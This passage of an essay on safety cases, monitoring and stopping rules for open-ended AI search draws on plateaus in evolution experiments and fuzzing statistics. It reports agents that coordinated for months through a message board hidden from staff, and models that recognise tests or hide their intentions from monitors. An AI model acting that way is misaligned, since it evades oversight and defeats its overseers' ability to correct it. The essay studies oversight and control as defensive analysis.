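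Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for all research that involved running AI agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to public release. These stages give a model more access to the world rather than more compute.

A safety case for open-ended search would be harder to write than one for an ordinary training run, because a search like OMNI-EPIC invents its tasks as it goes and the developer can't describe them beforehand. The argument would have to rely mainly on how well the system is isolated and monitored. The rule about invalidated cases would also be difficult to apply, since any sufficiently new artifact might undermine an assumption in the original argument. Pausing for every such artifact would leave the run making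 little progress, so someone would have to judge which ones matter.

### Who examines the artifacts

Human reviewers would struggle to keep pace with the search. The first toy search tested 100,000 candidates in 16.7 hours. If it kept 1% of them and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, the review would take 250 hours. Fifteen people would have to work for as long as the search had run, and thirty if more complicated artifacts doubled the reviewing time. They could review a sample instead, but finding nothing dangerous in a sample is weak evidence that the archive contains nothing rare and dangerous.

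Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which cheap automatic monitors screen every artifact and pass suspicious ones to more capable or expensive overseers. OpenAI built such a system after the July incident. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and more powerful AI models investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored. If the same overhead applied to an entire open-ended search with a fixed compute budget, the search would shrink by about a sixth.

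The monitors also take time. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after the system picks up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. At the speed of the 2019 POET runs, a search would complete about 105 iterations in that hour, or over a million trial walks with all the courses active. A later system called Control Room cuts off a job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that this doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to intervene. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often it has stopped jobs this way or how many of the alerts were false.

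The delay was far longer before the July incident. Forlini reports that the agents had worked together for months, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. The company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Monitoring an open-ended search this way depends on knowing in advance which branches are dangerous.

Some artifacts may behave differently when examined. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests. They also call for keeping a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions. Forlini cites research from Anthropic and others that found such reasoning isn't always an accurate account of a model's goals. Automated tests can also measure the wrong thing, which is why OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* pairs them with closer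 examination by experts.

The people who examine a run may have an interest in continuing it. OpenAI says that its stronger security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its dissenting reports and vetoes all come from inside the company. On November 16, it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work within the company for four months to investigate, among other things, whether monitors would detect a model's plans to subvert its safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. According to Singh, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had already reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems three weeks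 after training resumed.

The advantage of a staged run over live monitoring is that the search waits while the examiners work. They can take a year over a tranche if the developer is willing to pay for the delay. Even so, more time may not be enough if they can't understand what they are looking at. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that evolution produced brains, and neuroscientists still haven't worked out how the human brain operates. A search that produces entirely new kinds of AI system could pose a similar problem for its examiners. The developer would then have to decide whether to release another tranche without knowing what the last one had produced.

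## Does a flat curve mean that nothing more will be found?

In the 2020 POET experiments, the original system solved few new courses after about 20,000 of its 60,000 iterations. A cap set beyond such a plateau prevents no discoveries, dangerous or harmless, if the plateau is final. But if the system would eventually have started making discoveries again, what it finds depends on when the run stops.

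A curve can go flat for at least three reasons. The search may have found everything in its space. The next step may be so rare that the search hasn't reached it yet. Or the search may still be changing in ways that the chosen measure doesn't pick up. The plateau is final only in the first case, but the curve can look the same in all three.

### A trait that took 31,500 generations

The best-known case of a late discovery comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. His laboratory kept them evolving for decades. Every day, the researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria feed on, and citrate, which they can't use when oxygen is present. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a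 Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, calls this inability a defining trait of the species.

*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that none of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations occurred in each. By generation 31,500, one population could do it, and it then grew larger and more diverse. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the other eleven still couldn't after 30 years. A graph of citrate use would have stayed at zero for about 15 years in the first population and for all 30 years in the others.

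The number of mutations makes the delay surprising. *E. coli* has roughly 4.6 million DNA letters, so there are about 14 million ways to change a single letter. A billion mutations would include each one about 70 times on average. If one such change alone had been enough, citrate use would probably have appeared much sooner and more than once. The two main explanations are that the trait needs an extremely rare kind of mutation, such as a particular rearrangement of the DNA, or that it needs an ordinary mutation that works only in bacteria that already carry certain others.

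The laboratory could test these explanations because it freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them. Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from different points in the population's history. If the trait depended only on a rare mutation, a restart from the original bacteria would be as likely to produce it as a restart from generation 30,000. If it depended on earlier mutations, later restarts would be more likely to produce it. The results favoured accumulated mutations over a single sudden one, as The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* reported at the time. Ten years later, Leon and colleagues still considered it unclear why the trait had taken so long.

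The replays showed that while citrate use stayed at zero, one population was acquiring mutations that made it more likely. Similarly, an artifact in an archive that scores zero on the chosen measure may be a stepping stone to one that scores higher. A long plateau is therefore poor evidence that the remaining wait will also be long.

A model of human technology produces late starts of a similar kind. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, represent a society's technologies as one string of zeros and ones and its problems as another. The better the strings match, the more resources the society has, and resources determine how many changes it can try in each generation. If C is the length of both strings and E is the quality of the match, from 0 to 1, the resources are

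R = C·E − C·(1 − E).

With a match of 0.9, a society has 8 units of resources if its strings have length 10, and 800 if they have length 1,000. So a simple society gets few attempts at becoming more complex, and the number of attempts rises as it grows.

Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, for up to 10,000 generations. About 98% of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. Under strong selection on both strings, technologies averaged a length of only about 11, but in one run they reached 2,979. In some settings the growth was rare and began late. The model assumes that more complex problems offer more resources, so it can't show how often real searches behave like this. But it does show that fast growth can follow a long quiet period when a search gains computing through its own discoveries.

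### Slow progress that looks flat

Lenski's populations also provide a longer test of whether a slowing curve has a ceiling. To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved sample with a reference strain and compare how fast each one grows. An earlier analysis, by Michael Wiser and others, fitted two formulas to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness relative to the original bacteria and t for generations, they are

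w = 1 + 0.7007·t/(t + 4,431) and w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.0950.

The first formula can't exceed 1.7007, because the fraction can't exceed 1. The second, a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

| Generation | Fitness with a ceiling | Fitness without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

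Between generations 10,000 and 50,000, the two curves stay within about 3% of each other. They differ widely in the last row, but at 6.6 generations a day it would take about 415 years to get there. Even so, the formula without a ceiling fitted the data much better. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later ones accurately, while the formula with a ceiling predicted too little improvement. Nautilus' *Can Life Ever Be Perfectly Adapted to Its Environment* describes bacteria exceeding the levels at which the researchers had expected them to stop.

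*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both formulas on 10,000 new generations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the formula with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the one without predicted 3.9%. The average gain in nine populations was 5.1%. Measuring this reliably took more than 1,100 competitions. Three of the nine populations showed no significant gain over one of the two 10,000-generation intervals, so someone who watched only one of those three could have mistaken about four years of slow improvement for a plateau.

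Even these data can't establish that fitness has no limit. Lenski and colleagues conclude that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time". *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that the slowing rise in fitness alone gives little power to distinguish between competing models of its cause, including models in which mutations don't affect one another directly. In research on open-ended evolution, *The Boundedness Illusion* finds that projecting a ceiling from the early part of a run underestimates what evolution can still achieve.

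In *Evolution isn't over until you click stop*, Olson describes nearly drawing a false conclusion for this reason. He was using a computer simulation to test whether attacks by predators cause prey to evolve swarming. He compared three kinds of attack and measured swarming by how many other prey were near each animal. After 1,200 generations, his usual run length, swarming had evolved under two of the three. Under the third, in which predators attacked at random, he found no statistically significant change since the first generation and was ready to conclude that random attacks don't favour swarming.

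A colleague who worked on Lenski's experiment asked whether the runs had been long enough. After 2,000 generations, the change under random attacks was significant, and after 10,000 it was plain on the graph. Swarms became visible after about 20,000 generations, roughly 20 times as long as they took in the other treatments, and Olson continued the runs to 50,000. The apparent plateau was the beginning of a slow rise. If the runs had been capped at 1,200 generations, these swarms would not have evolved, and Olson would have believed that they never would.

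Olson's simulation and the bacterial experiment both had steady selection in one direction, which may make slow progress more likely than in an open-ended search. Olson also knew he was looking for swarming. If the search could have produced any behaviour, he might not have measured swarming.

### Artificial worlds that stopped inventing

Many artificial worlds seem to stop producing new things. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) write that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. The usual examples are Tierra and Avida, in which self-copying programs compete for room in a computer. But whether Avida reaches a plateau depends on what is measured. Wiser (2015) found that fitness in both Avida's simplest and its most complex environments followed the same power law as Lenski's bacteria. A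 population can therefore keep getting better at copying itself without producing anything an observer would call a new kind of program.

Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures, offers a more controlled example. A creature reproduces if it crawls to a spot where the colours of the ground match its own body closely enough. The experimenter can tighten or relax this minimal criterion. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley ran the world 50 times from the same starting creature. Each run covered 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. They measured exploration by dividing all possible body colours into 216 categories and counting how many the creatures filled.

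| Match required | Runs | Colour categories filled, out of 216 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 on average | Bodies and behaviour kept changing |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Behaviour was the most varied |
| None | 10 | 216 | Creatures stopped trying to settle, and the world stagnated |

An easier pass mark let creatures explore far more of the same world, so the search that stagnated at 95% hadn't exhausted that world. The strict pass mark rejected most variations, so successful new ones were rare. Soros and colleagues suggest that a longer run might make up for an overly strict pass mark, though they didn't test this. If they're right, a cap would affect a strict search more than a lenient one.

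The bottom two rows show how a measure can mislead. Both conditions filled every category, so the count was the same for the most varied world and for one that had stopped changing. The count also couldn't rise above 216, however much novelty a run produced. Soros and colleagues noticed the difference because they also watched the worlds and recorded how often creatures settled successfully.

Michel and colleagues studied Flow-Lenia, a system that simulates matter flowing across a grid, with each piece carrying its own rules of movement. They ran each of 40 varied worlds at six grid sizes for seven lengths of time, from 5,000 to 320,000 steps. Worlds on the smallest grid seemed to settle within 10,000 to 40,000 steps. On the largest grid, which has 36 times the area, even 320,000 steps may not have been enough for them to settle.

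Many worlds changed quickly at first and then formed large, stable patterns. In sufficiently long runs, those patterns broke up and the pieces moved chaotically again. Someone who ended a run during the stable stage could have wrongly concluded that the changes were over. It is less clear that the later stage produced anything new, since it resembled the first. The measures didn't settle this either. Total activity rose in longer runs, but activity per unit of matter and time fell. Some coarse measures of how the matter was spread out gave nearly the same value for every world.

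A few researchers report worlds that haven't stopped producing new things. Soros and colleagues cite two papers by Alastair Channon, who classified evolution in his system Geb as unbounded. He relied on activity statistics, which track how long advantageous genotypes persist. A finite run can show that such a statistic was still rising when the run ended, but not that it would rise forever. Soros and colleagues call the measurement of open-endedness contentious. They had to devise other measures for Chromaria because activity statistics didn't suit runs in which every creature reproduces.

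### How to tell the causes apart

A developer who sees a flat curve can try three tests: apply another measure to the saved artifacts, continue several copies of the run with different random seeds, or enlarge the search space. The expected results depend on why the curve is flat.

| Cause of the plateau | Another measure | Copies with new seeds | A larger space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted space | Still flat | All stay flat | New artifacts appear |
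| Rare next step | Usually still flat | Some copies rise, at different times | May have little effect |
| Blind measure | Rises | All look flat on the old measure | May still look flat on the old measure |

In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) ran versions of all three tests on one artificial world. Its square grid contains cells of many types, and neighbouring cells form patterns. A fixed mathematical function gives every pattern an arbitrary score. When two patterns compete, the higher-scoring one copies itself over the other, and some of its cells mutate or die. The score resembles an objective, but reaching a particular value doesn't end the run, and patterns can also succeed by taking up space.

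The researchers ran their earlier experiments for 2,000 steps each and the new ones for 20,000. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, typical patterns stayed at two or three cells throughout. By that measure, the longer runs had reached a plateau.

Horiguchi and Sayama then counted distinct patterns instead. On a grid 200 cells wide, this number kept rising with no clear sign of levelling off, so change was continuing that the size measure had not detected. But the new measure may overstate novelty. The earlier experiments used 1,000 cell types, which gives a billion ways to fill any three-cell shape. A run could produce new combinations for a very long time without producing anything more interesting than another set of three cells. In the terms of Hughes and colleagues, such a stream is novel in a trivial sense but may not be learnable.

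Repeated runs revealed a rare change. On grids 320 cells wide, five of ten runs suddenly began producing enormous patterns, while the other five still had small ones after 20,000 steps. The change began at widely varying times, and on these larger grids the share of runs that had made it grew gradually. A developer who had seen only one of the runs that still had small patterns would have had no sign that the change was possible.

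The third test showed that the plateau on smaller grids did not mean the space was exhausted. None of the ten runs on grids 300 cells wide produced enormous patterns, while half of those on grids 320 cells wide did, so a 14% increase in area seemed to have ended the plateau. Horiguchi and Sayama then joined the opposite edges of the grid, without adding cells, so that a pattern leaving one side came back on the other. Enormous patterns then appeared in 29 of 30 runs, on every grid size from 200 to 360 and within 5,000 steps.

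On the grid 200 cells wide, the largest pattern covered about 26,000 of the 40,000 cells. The grid had plenty of room, but its edges cut growing patterns short before they could take over. Raising the mutation rate on a grid of that size also ended the plateau. If the researchers had only tried larger grids, they might have concluded that nothing more could be found on the small ones.

The enormous patterns aren't clearly an advance. A single one comes to account for nearly all the copying, and its success depends less on its score than on the space it occupies. A developer who tracked only size would see a sharp rise just as one pattern was crowding out the others. Horiguchi and Sayama also warn that they used only ten runs per grid size, and five per size for grids with joined edges, so the exact width at which the change begins is uncertain.

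Continuing several copies of the original POET from its plateau would help show whether it had missed a rare step. Biologists already use such replays. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) describe some that traced the origins of citrate use, a virus's ability to enter cells by a new route, and resistance to an antibiotic. They also applied the method to Avida's programs.

A plateau is stronger evidence if the developer continues several copies of the run. Suppose that a discovery takes 100,000 evaluations on average and is equally likely at every evaluation. A single run would go 20,000 evaluations without it 82% of the time, so a plateau of that length would be weak evidence that nothing more will be found. If the developer continued ten copies for 20,000 evaluations each, at least one would make the discovery 86% of the time. But if the discovery took ten million evaluations on average, all ten copies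 would miss it 98% of the time. If every copy fails, it is therefore unlikely that a common discovery was missed, but the failure is almost no evidence against very rare ones, which may be the ones a safety cap is meant to prevent.

Each copy also needs the whole archive, because the most common or highest-scoring artifacts alone may not include the necessary stepping stone.

No one can prove that nothing is left to find unless they can list the whole space. A developer could list every combination of POET's stumps and gaps, but the list wouldn't show which courses a future walker could cross. For programs or written notes, the list would be far too long to make.

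The tests also carry different risks. Remeasuring saved artifacts requires no further search. Running more copies uses additional budget, and enlarging the space starts a new search that could find things the old one might never have found. If the developer stopped the run to avoid a dangerous artifact, either of the last two tests could produce it.

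## Can a stopping rule be justified when there is no target?

Tests for a plateau rarely prove that a search has finished, so a developer who wants the program to stop by itself must decide in advance what observation would justify stopping. That depends on why the developer wants it to stop. Stopping to save money requires much weaker evidence than concluding that the search has found everything, or that whatever it finds next will be harmless.

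### Rules that need a score

The simplest rule ends a search when it reaches a target, such as the error of 10⁻⁸ in the benchmark described earlier. Open-ended search has no such target. A developer could tell POET to stop after 100 solved courses, but that number only reflects how many courses the developer wants. Reaching it would not show that the search has run out of new ones.

Another common rule ends a search after k generations without improvement. It needs a score that can improve and a reason for choosing k. In directed search, trials on similar problems can provide that reason by showing how many generations usually pass between improvements. An open-ended search is supposed to explore areas unlike those it has already covered, so earlier gaps between improvements may not predict later ones well.

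Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpEvolve*, show how plateau detection works when there is a score. Their system uses language models to write programs for 11 mathematical problems, such as packing circles, and scores each program automatically. If the best score hasn't improved for a set number of generations, a language model works out what the top-scoring programs have in common, and the system directs the search toward other ideas. The run ends only after 200 programs. The paper describes its tasks as open-ended, but each has a fixed way to score programs.

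The results suggest why changing strategy may be wiser than stopping. In one problem, programs fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. A simpler system called SCS averaged 413 spheres when it tested ten programs in each of 20 generations, but it reached 582 in every run when it tested 20 in each of ten. Both versions tested 200 programs, so a run that had levelled off at 413 would have been well short of what the same system could achieve.

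Chen and colleagues also prove that a larger budget can't overcome some plateaus. Suppose every program tested so far uses either both of two ideas or neither, so no one can tell from the scores which idea matters. If the search never tests one idea without the other, then in at least one case it falls short of the best program on average, however many programs it tests. A flat score may therefore mean only that the search has stopped varying its proposals.

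A no-progress rule is easier to justify for a single test than for a whole run. *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Arza, Le Goff and Hart, 2023) describes a rule that ends a robot's test early if its score stays below that of the best robot so far, after allowing for a grace period. The rule saved up to 75% of the computing time. It assumes that a robot doing badly partway through will probably do badly at the end, but in open-ended search even a robot that does badly at the end may be a stepping stone.

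### No news for a while

Software testing offers a closer parallel to open-ended search. Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. AFL, a popular fuzzer, makes random changes to stored inputs and keeps the new versions that trigger new behaviour, so its store works much like an archive. Its developers want it to find bugs, but no particular bug ends the run. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues write in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that a fuzzer "can literally run forever".

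AFL can be set to stop, from its hundredth pass through the stored inputs onwards, after any pass that reveals no new path, meaning a new route through the program's code. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compared this rule with longer runs, ten for each of six programs. On OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, AFL would have stopped after six hours with about 1,041 paths, but by 100 hours it had found 1,444. On the video library FFmpeg, the rule would have kept AFL running beyond 48 hours, although the next 52 hours added only about a dozen paths to more than 2,500.

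The time since the last discovery is a noisy signal because it depends on a single event. Between hours 12 and 24 of another of Böhme's AFL runs, the estimated average wait for a new path grew from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. Yet the time since the last new path fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which would have suggested that the search was becoming more productive.

### Weitzman's rule: stop when the expected gain is below the cost

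In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when to stop a search that costs money. The searcher faces a set of closed boxes, pays to open each one and finally keeps the best prize. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) sets out his solution. Each box has an index g, which is the value of a prize already in hand that would make opening the box exactly break even. If V is the unknown prize and c the cost of opening the box, g satisfies

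E[max(V − g, 0)] = c.

The left-hand side is the average improvement over a prize worth g, counting a worse prize as no improvement. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of index and to stop when the best prize found so far is worth at least as much as the index of every unopened box.

Suppose every box costs $2 and holds a prize that is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. If the best prize so far is g, opening another box improves on it by an average of (100 − g)²/200, which equals the $2 cost when g is $80. The searcher should therefore stop at the first prize of $80 or more. If boxes cost only 50 cents, the threshold would rise to $90.

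This calculation requires the searcher to know how likely each prize is. Suppose that one box in a thousand holds $10,000. Another box is then worth about $10 on average, even to someone who already has $90, so the searcher should keep paying $2 until the large prize turns up. But 100 boxes would contain no such prize about 90% of the time, so a searcher who had opened 100 without finding one could hardly tell whether such prizes existed, and therefore whether to continue.

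*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adapts Weitzman's rule to searches that build a statistical model of the scores as they go. In these searches, one result can change the forecast for others, which Weitzman's original problem doesn't allow. However, the model still has to predict a score.

Stepping stones cause a further problem. In open-ended search, opening one box can make new boxes available, with prizes that nobody could have included in the original calculation.

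### Why the definition of open-endedness gives no rule

A developer might instead try to stop when the system no longer meets the definition of open-endedness. As noted earlier, no finite run can confirm that a system meets it. No finite run can refute the novelty condition either, because a less predictable artifact may always come later.

Suppose the observer's knowledge is frozen at round 100. The artifact from round 200 has an average prediction error of 0.8, and no artifact up to round 1,000 has a larger one. This doesn't refute novelty, because the artifact from round 1,001 might. If that artifact has an error of 0.9, novelty still isn't confirmed, because the definition requires a later artifact that is even harder to predict.

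If the observer's average error over repeated runs rose as it saw more artifacts, that could be evidence against the learnability condition. But it would only show that the observer could no longer make sense of the artifacts. The search might still be producing them, including dangerous ones.

An observer can check the weaker, finite version of the definition once the run reaches the chosen time horizon. Someone has to choose that horizon, so it works as a budget. If a system met the full definition, there would always be more to find, so a rule that waited for the search to finish would never end the run. Even full knowledge of the program might not help, given the undecidability results described earlier.

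### Counting novel artifacts

Without a score to track, a developer can use a count of novelties such as ANNECS and stop the search when the count stops rising. One difficulty is that ANNECS counts a course only after a walker solves it, which took an average of 2,178 iterations for extremely challenging courses in the 2019 POET runs.

Suppose a rule stops the search after 1,500 iterations without a new credit. The latest credit comes at iteration 10,000, just as the search creates an extremely challenging course that will take the average time to solve. The rule ends the run at iteration 11,500, almost 700 iterations before the course would have earned a credit. A longer waiting period would help with this course, but later courses may take even longer. The delay is also a problem if the developer is worried about the environments themselves, since a worrying one could exist for thousands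 of iterations before it is added to the count.

Whether a stopping rule is justified also depends on what it measures. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) followed several fuzzers for 72 hours. Their code coverage stayed largely flat after the first six hours, while measures of the bugs they were finding kept changing. A rule based on code coverage could have stopped them while they were still finding bugs. The fuzzers also differed in when their bug counts levelled off, so a waiting period that suited one might not have suited another.

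### Estimating what remains unseen

The best statistical candidate for a stopping rule estimates how likely the next discovery is, rather than waiting for discoveries to stop. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme applied them to software testing by treating each input as an animal and each path through the program as a species.

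Suppose a search has produced 1,000 artifacts, which the developer has sorted into kinds, and 20 kinds have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next artifact will be of a new kind is

f₁/n = 20/1,000 = 2%,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of artifacts. To see why, imagine shuffling the 1,000 artifacts and asking whether the last one is new. It is new only if no other artifact is of the same kind, which is true of exactly 20 of them. If the order in which artifacts appear makes no difference, the next one should behave much like that last one.

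The number of kinds still unseen is harder to estimate. The ecologist and statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound from f₁ and f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 10, the bound is approximately

f₁²/(2f₂) = 20²/(2 × 10) = 20 kinds.

The reasoning is simplest when the rare kinds are all equally common. If each kind appeared once on average in a sample of this size, about as many kinds would appear zero times as once, and half as many would appear twice. The sample fits that pattern, with 20 kinds seen once and 10 seen twice, which suggests that about 20 more have not appeared at all.

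If some kinds are much rarer than others, the true number can be far higher. Suppose there were another million kinds, each with a probability of one in a trillion. The chance that any of them would appear among 1,000 artifacts is only 1 in 1,000, so the observed counts and the resulting bound of 20 would almost certainly be unchanged. A small number from Chao's formula therefore can't show that a search is nearly complete.

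Böhme tested AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a program library for reading images. The estimates after 12 and 24 hours were very different:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Lower bound on unseen paths | About 1,430 | About 107 |
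| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Böhme suggests continuing after 12 hours and probably stopping after 24. This was reasonably good advice about the use of computing time, because another six days of testing added only about 300 paths to the 5,100 or so already found. But the total of about 5,200 paths implied by the 24-hour figures was too low, since AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

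Open-ended search makes these estimates harder to use. Many such systems reject anything too similar to what they already have, so nearly every artifact in the archive is one of a kind. Applied to the archive, the Good–Turing formula would put the chance that the next artifact is new at nearly 100%, however long the run had lasted. For a similar reason, Böhme excludes a class of fuzzers designed to make every input follow a new path. To use the formula, a developer would at least have to count the rejected proposals as well.

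The developer also has to decide what counts as a kind. If 1,000 mazes all have different layouts, classifying them by layout gives an estimate of 100%. If they all have between five and ten rooms, and each number of rooms has come up many times, classifying them by number of rooms gives 0%. The same run would continue under the first classification and stop under the second. Even biologists find classification difficult. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

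A related problem arises when one artifact has many features. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth test of a program reaches a rarely used section and covers about a thousand new pieces of code. The usual calculation divides the 1,021 pieces seen only once by the 100 tests, giving a "probability" of 1,021%. The paper's estimator instead counts the tests that contain at least one such piece. Three of the 100 do, so the estimate is 3%. In experiments on eight real programs, stopping at a fixed threshold would have wasted about seven times as much of testers' time with the usual estimate as with the new one.

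### When a search changes its own proposals

The shuffling argument assumes that each kind keeps the same probability throughout the run. Open-ended search breaks this assumption because new artifacts are built from earlier ones. In the five-step example, the final artifact becomes far more likely once the search has completed the fourth step. Shuffling the artifacts would put descendants before their ancestors.

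Some systems also change the language model that does the searching. *From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026) studies program searches in which the model receives further training on the results of its own proposals. Each update can change what the model is likely to propose next, even if the archive stays the same. These searches have a fixed score, but the effect does not depend on having one.

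In AFL's libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the six-hour mark, but then it rose sharply and eventually passed 5,000. Böhme explains that such jumps can happen when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", such as the identifier that must appear at the start of a file before a program will read the rest. Once the fuzzer has the identifier, it can reach many more paths. Forecasts can miss these jumps even over a few minutes. After ten minutes of one run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

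Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, analysed how the chance of finding a particular error rises during a run, and introduced two classes of estimators that account for the change. Another method averages the fuzzer's behaviour over many stretches of a run, then extrapolates as if the fuzzer had behaved that way throughout. Lee and Böhme's estimator rests on theory that assumes fixed probabilities, but they also tested it on fuzzers that learn from feedback. Its error was up to ten times smaller than that of the usual estimate.

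A simpler approach is to wait until feedback no longer changes much. One proposal is that this happens when the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice, and that estimates are reliable from then on. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test this by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback and by using artificial programs in which every part is known to be reachable. They note that earlier evaluations found systematic underestimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. They also say it is unclear whether the effect of feedback shrinks steadily or can grow again late in a run.

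Waiting works for AFL, to the extent that it does, because AFL adds an input to its store only when it finds something new, so its proposals change less as discoveries become rarer. Developers of open-ended search hope that discoveries won't become rarer. Enhanced POET was still producing new courses at a nearly constant rate late in its runs, so its proposals may have kept changing too. A search that keeps making discoveries may never reach the stage at which these estimates become reliable.

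A developer could create that stage artificially by freezing the archive and the searcher, then drawing 1,000 proposals without adding any of them. The probabilities would then stay fixed, so the Good–Turing estimate would apply, but only to artifacts one step away from the frozen archive. At the start of the five-step example, these draws would probably reveal the first step but provide almost no information about the fifth.

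Some guarantees require no estimation during the run. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) calculates, before any testing, the number of random tests after which more would add negligible coverage. The calculation needs only the number of statements or branches in the program. Open-ended search cannot use this otherwise ideal way to set a budget, because the bound excludes any method that learns from its own results, and the calculation would need the number of possible inventions, which nobody knows.

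### What a clean record allows

A developer concerned about safety may want to know how much reassurance a run provides if it has done no harm so far. Suppose the search has produced 1,000 artifacts, a perfectly reliable test has found them all harmless, and each artifact has the same independent probability p of being harmful. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^1,000.

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, and lower for any larger p. Statisticians therefore treat 0.3% as the 95% upper bound on the rate. If the rate were that high, the chance of at least one harmful artifact in the next 1,000 would be 95%.

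The bound is the highest rate that is reasonably plausible given the record, and the true rate could be zero. For a single best guess, Böhme mentions Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next artifact is harmful at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones, or about 0.1% here. The rule assumes that all rates between 0 and 1 are initially equally likely. Under the same assumption, the chance of at least one harmful artifact in the next 1,000 is about 50%.

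| Artifacts so far, all harmless | 95% upper bound on the harmful rate | Chance of harm in the next 1,000 at that bound | Chance under Laplace's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% | 1% |
| 298,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.3% |

To bring the figure in the third column down to 1%, the clean record has to be about 300 times as long as the period it is meant to cover. Doubling a run never meets that standard, because after any number of harmless artifacts, producing the same number again is compatible with a 95% chance of harm.

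These figures are optimistic for open-ended search. They assume a constant rate, but the search may reach a stepping stone that makes harmful artifacts much more common. If the rate rises from zero to 1% after the first 1,000 artifacts, the next 1,000 will almost certainly include a harmful one, but the first 1,000 provide no evidence that the rate will rise. The figures also assume a perfect test. If the test misses half of all harmful artifacts, the upper bound on the rate after 1,000 artifacts pass doubles to 0.6%.

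The Good–Turing estimate can give a higher risk than Laplace's rule because it counts every new kind as potentially harmful. After AFL had run on libjpeg-turbo for 24 hours without finding a crash, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a crash on the next input at about 8 in a billion, while the chance of a new path was about 100 times higher. Böhme uses the larger figure as an upper bound on the risk. This makes sense for a fuzzer that has begun to repeat itself, but the bound would be too high to be reassuring for a search that keeps producing new kinds.

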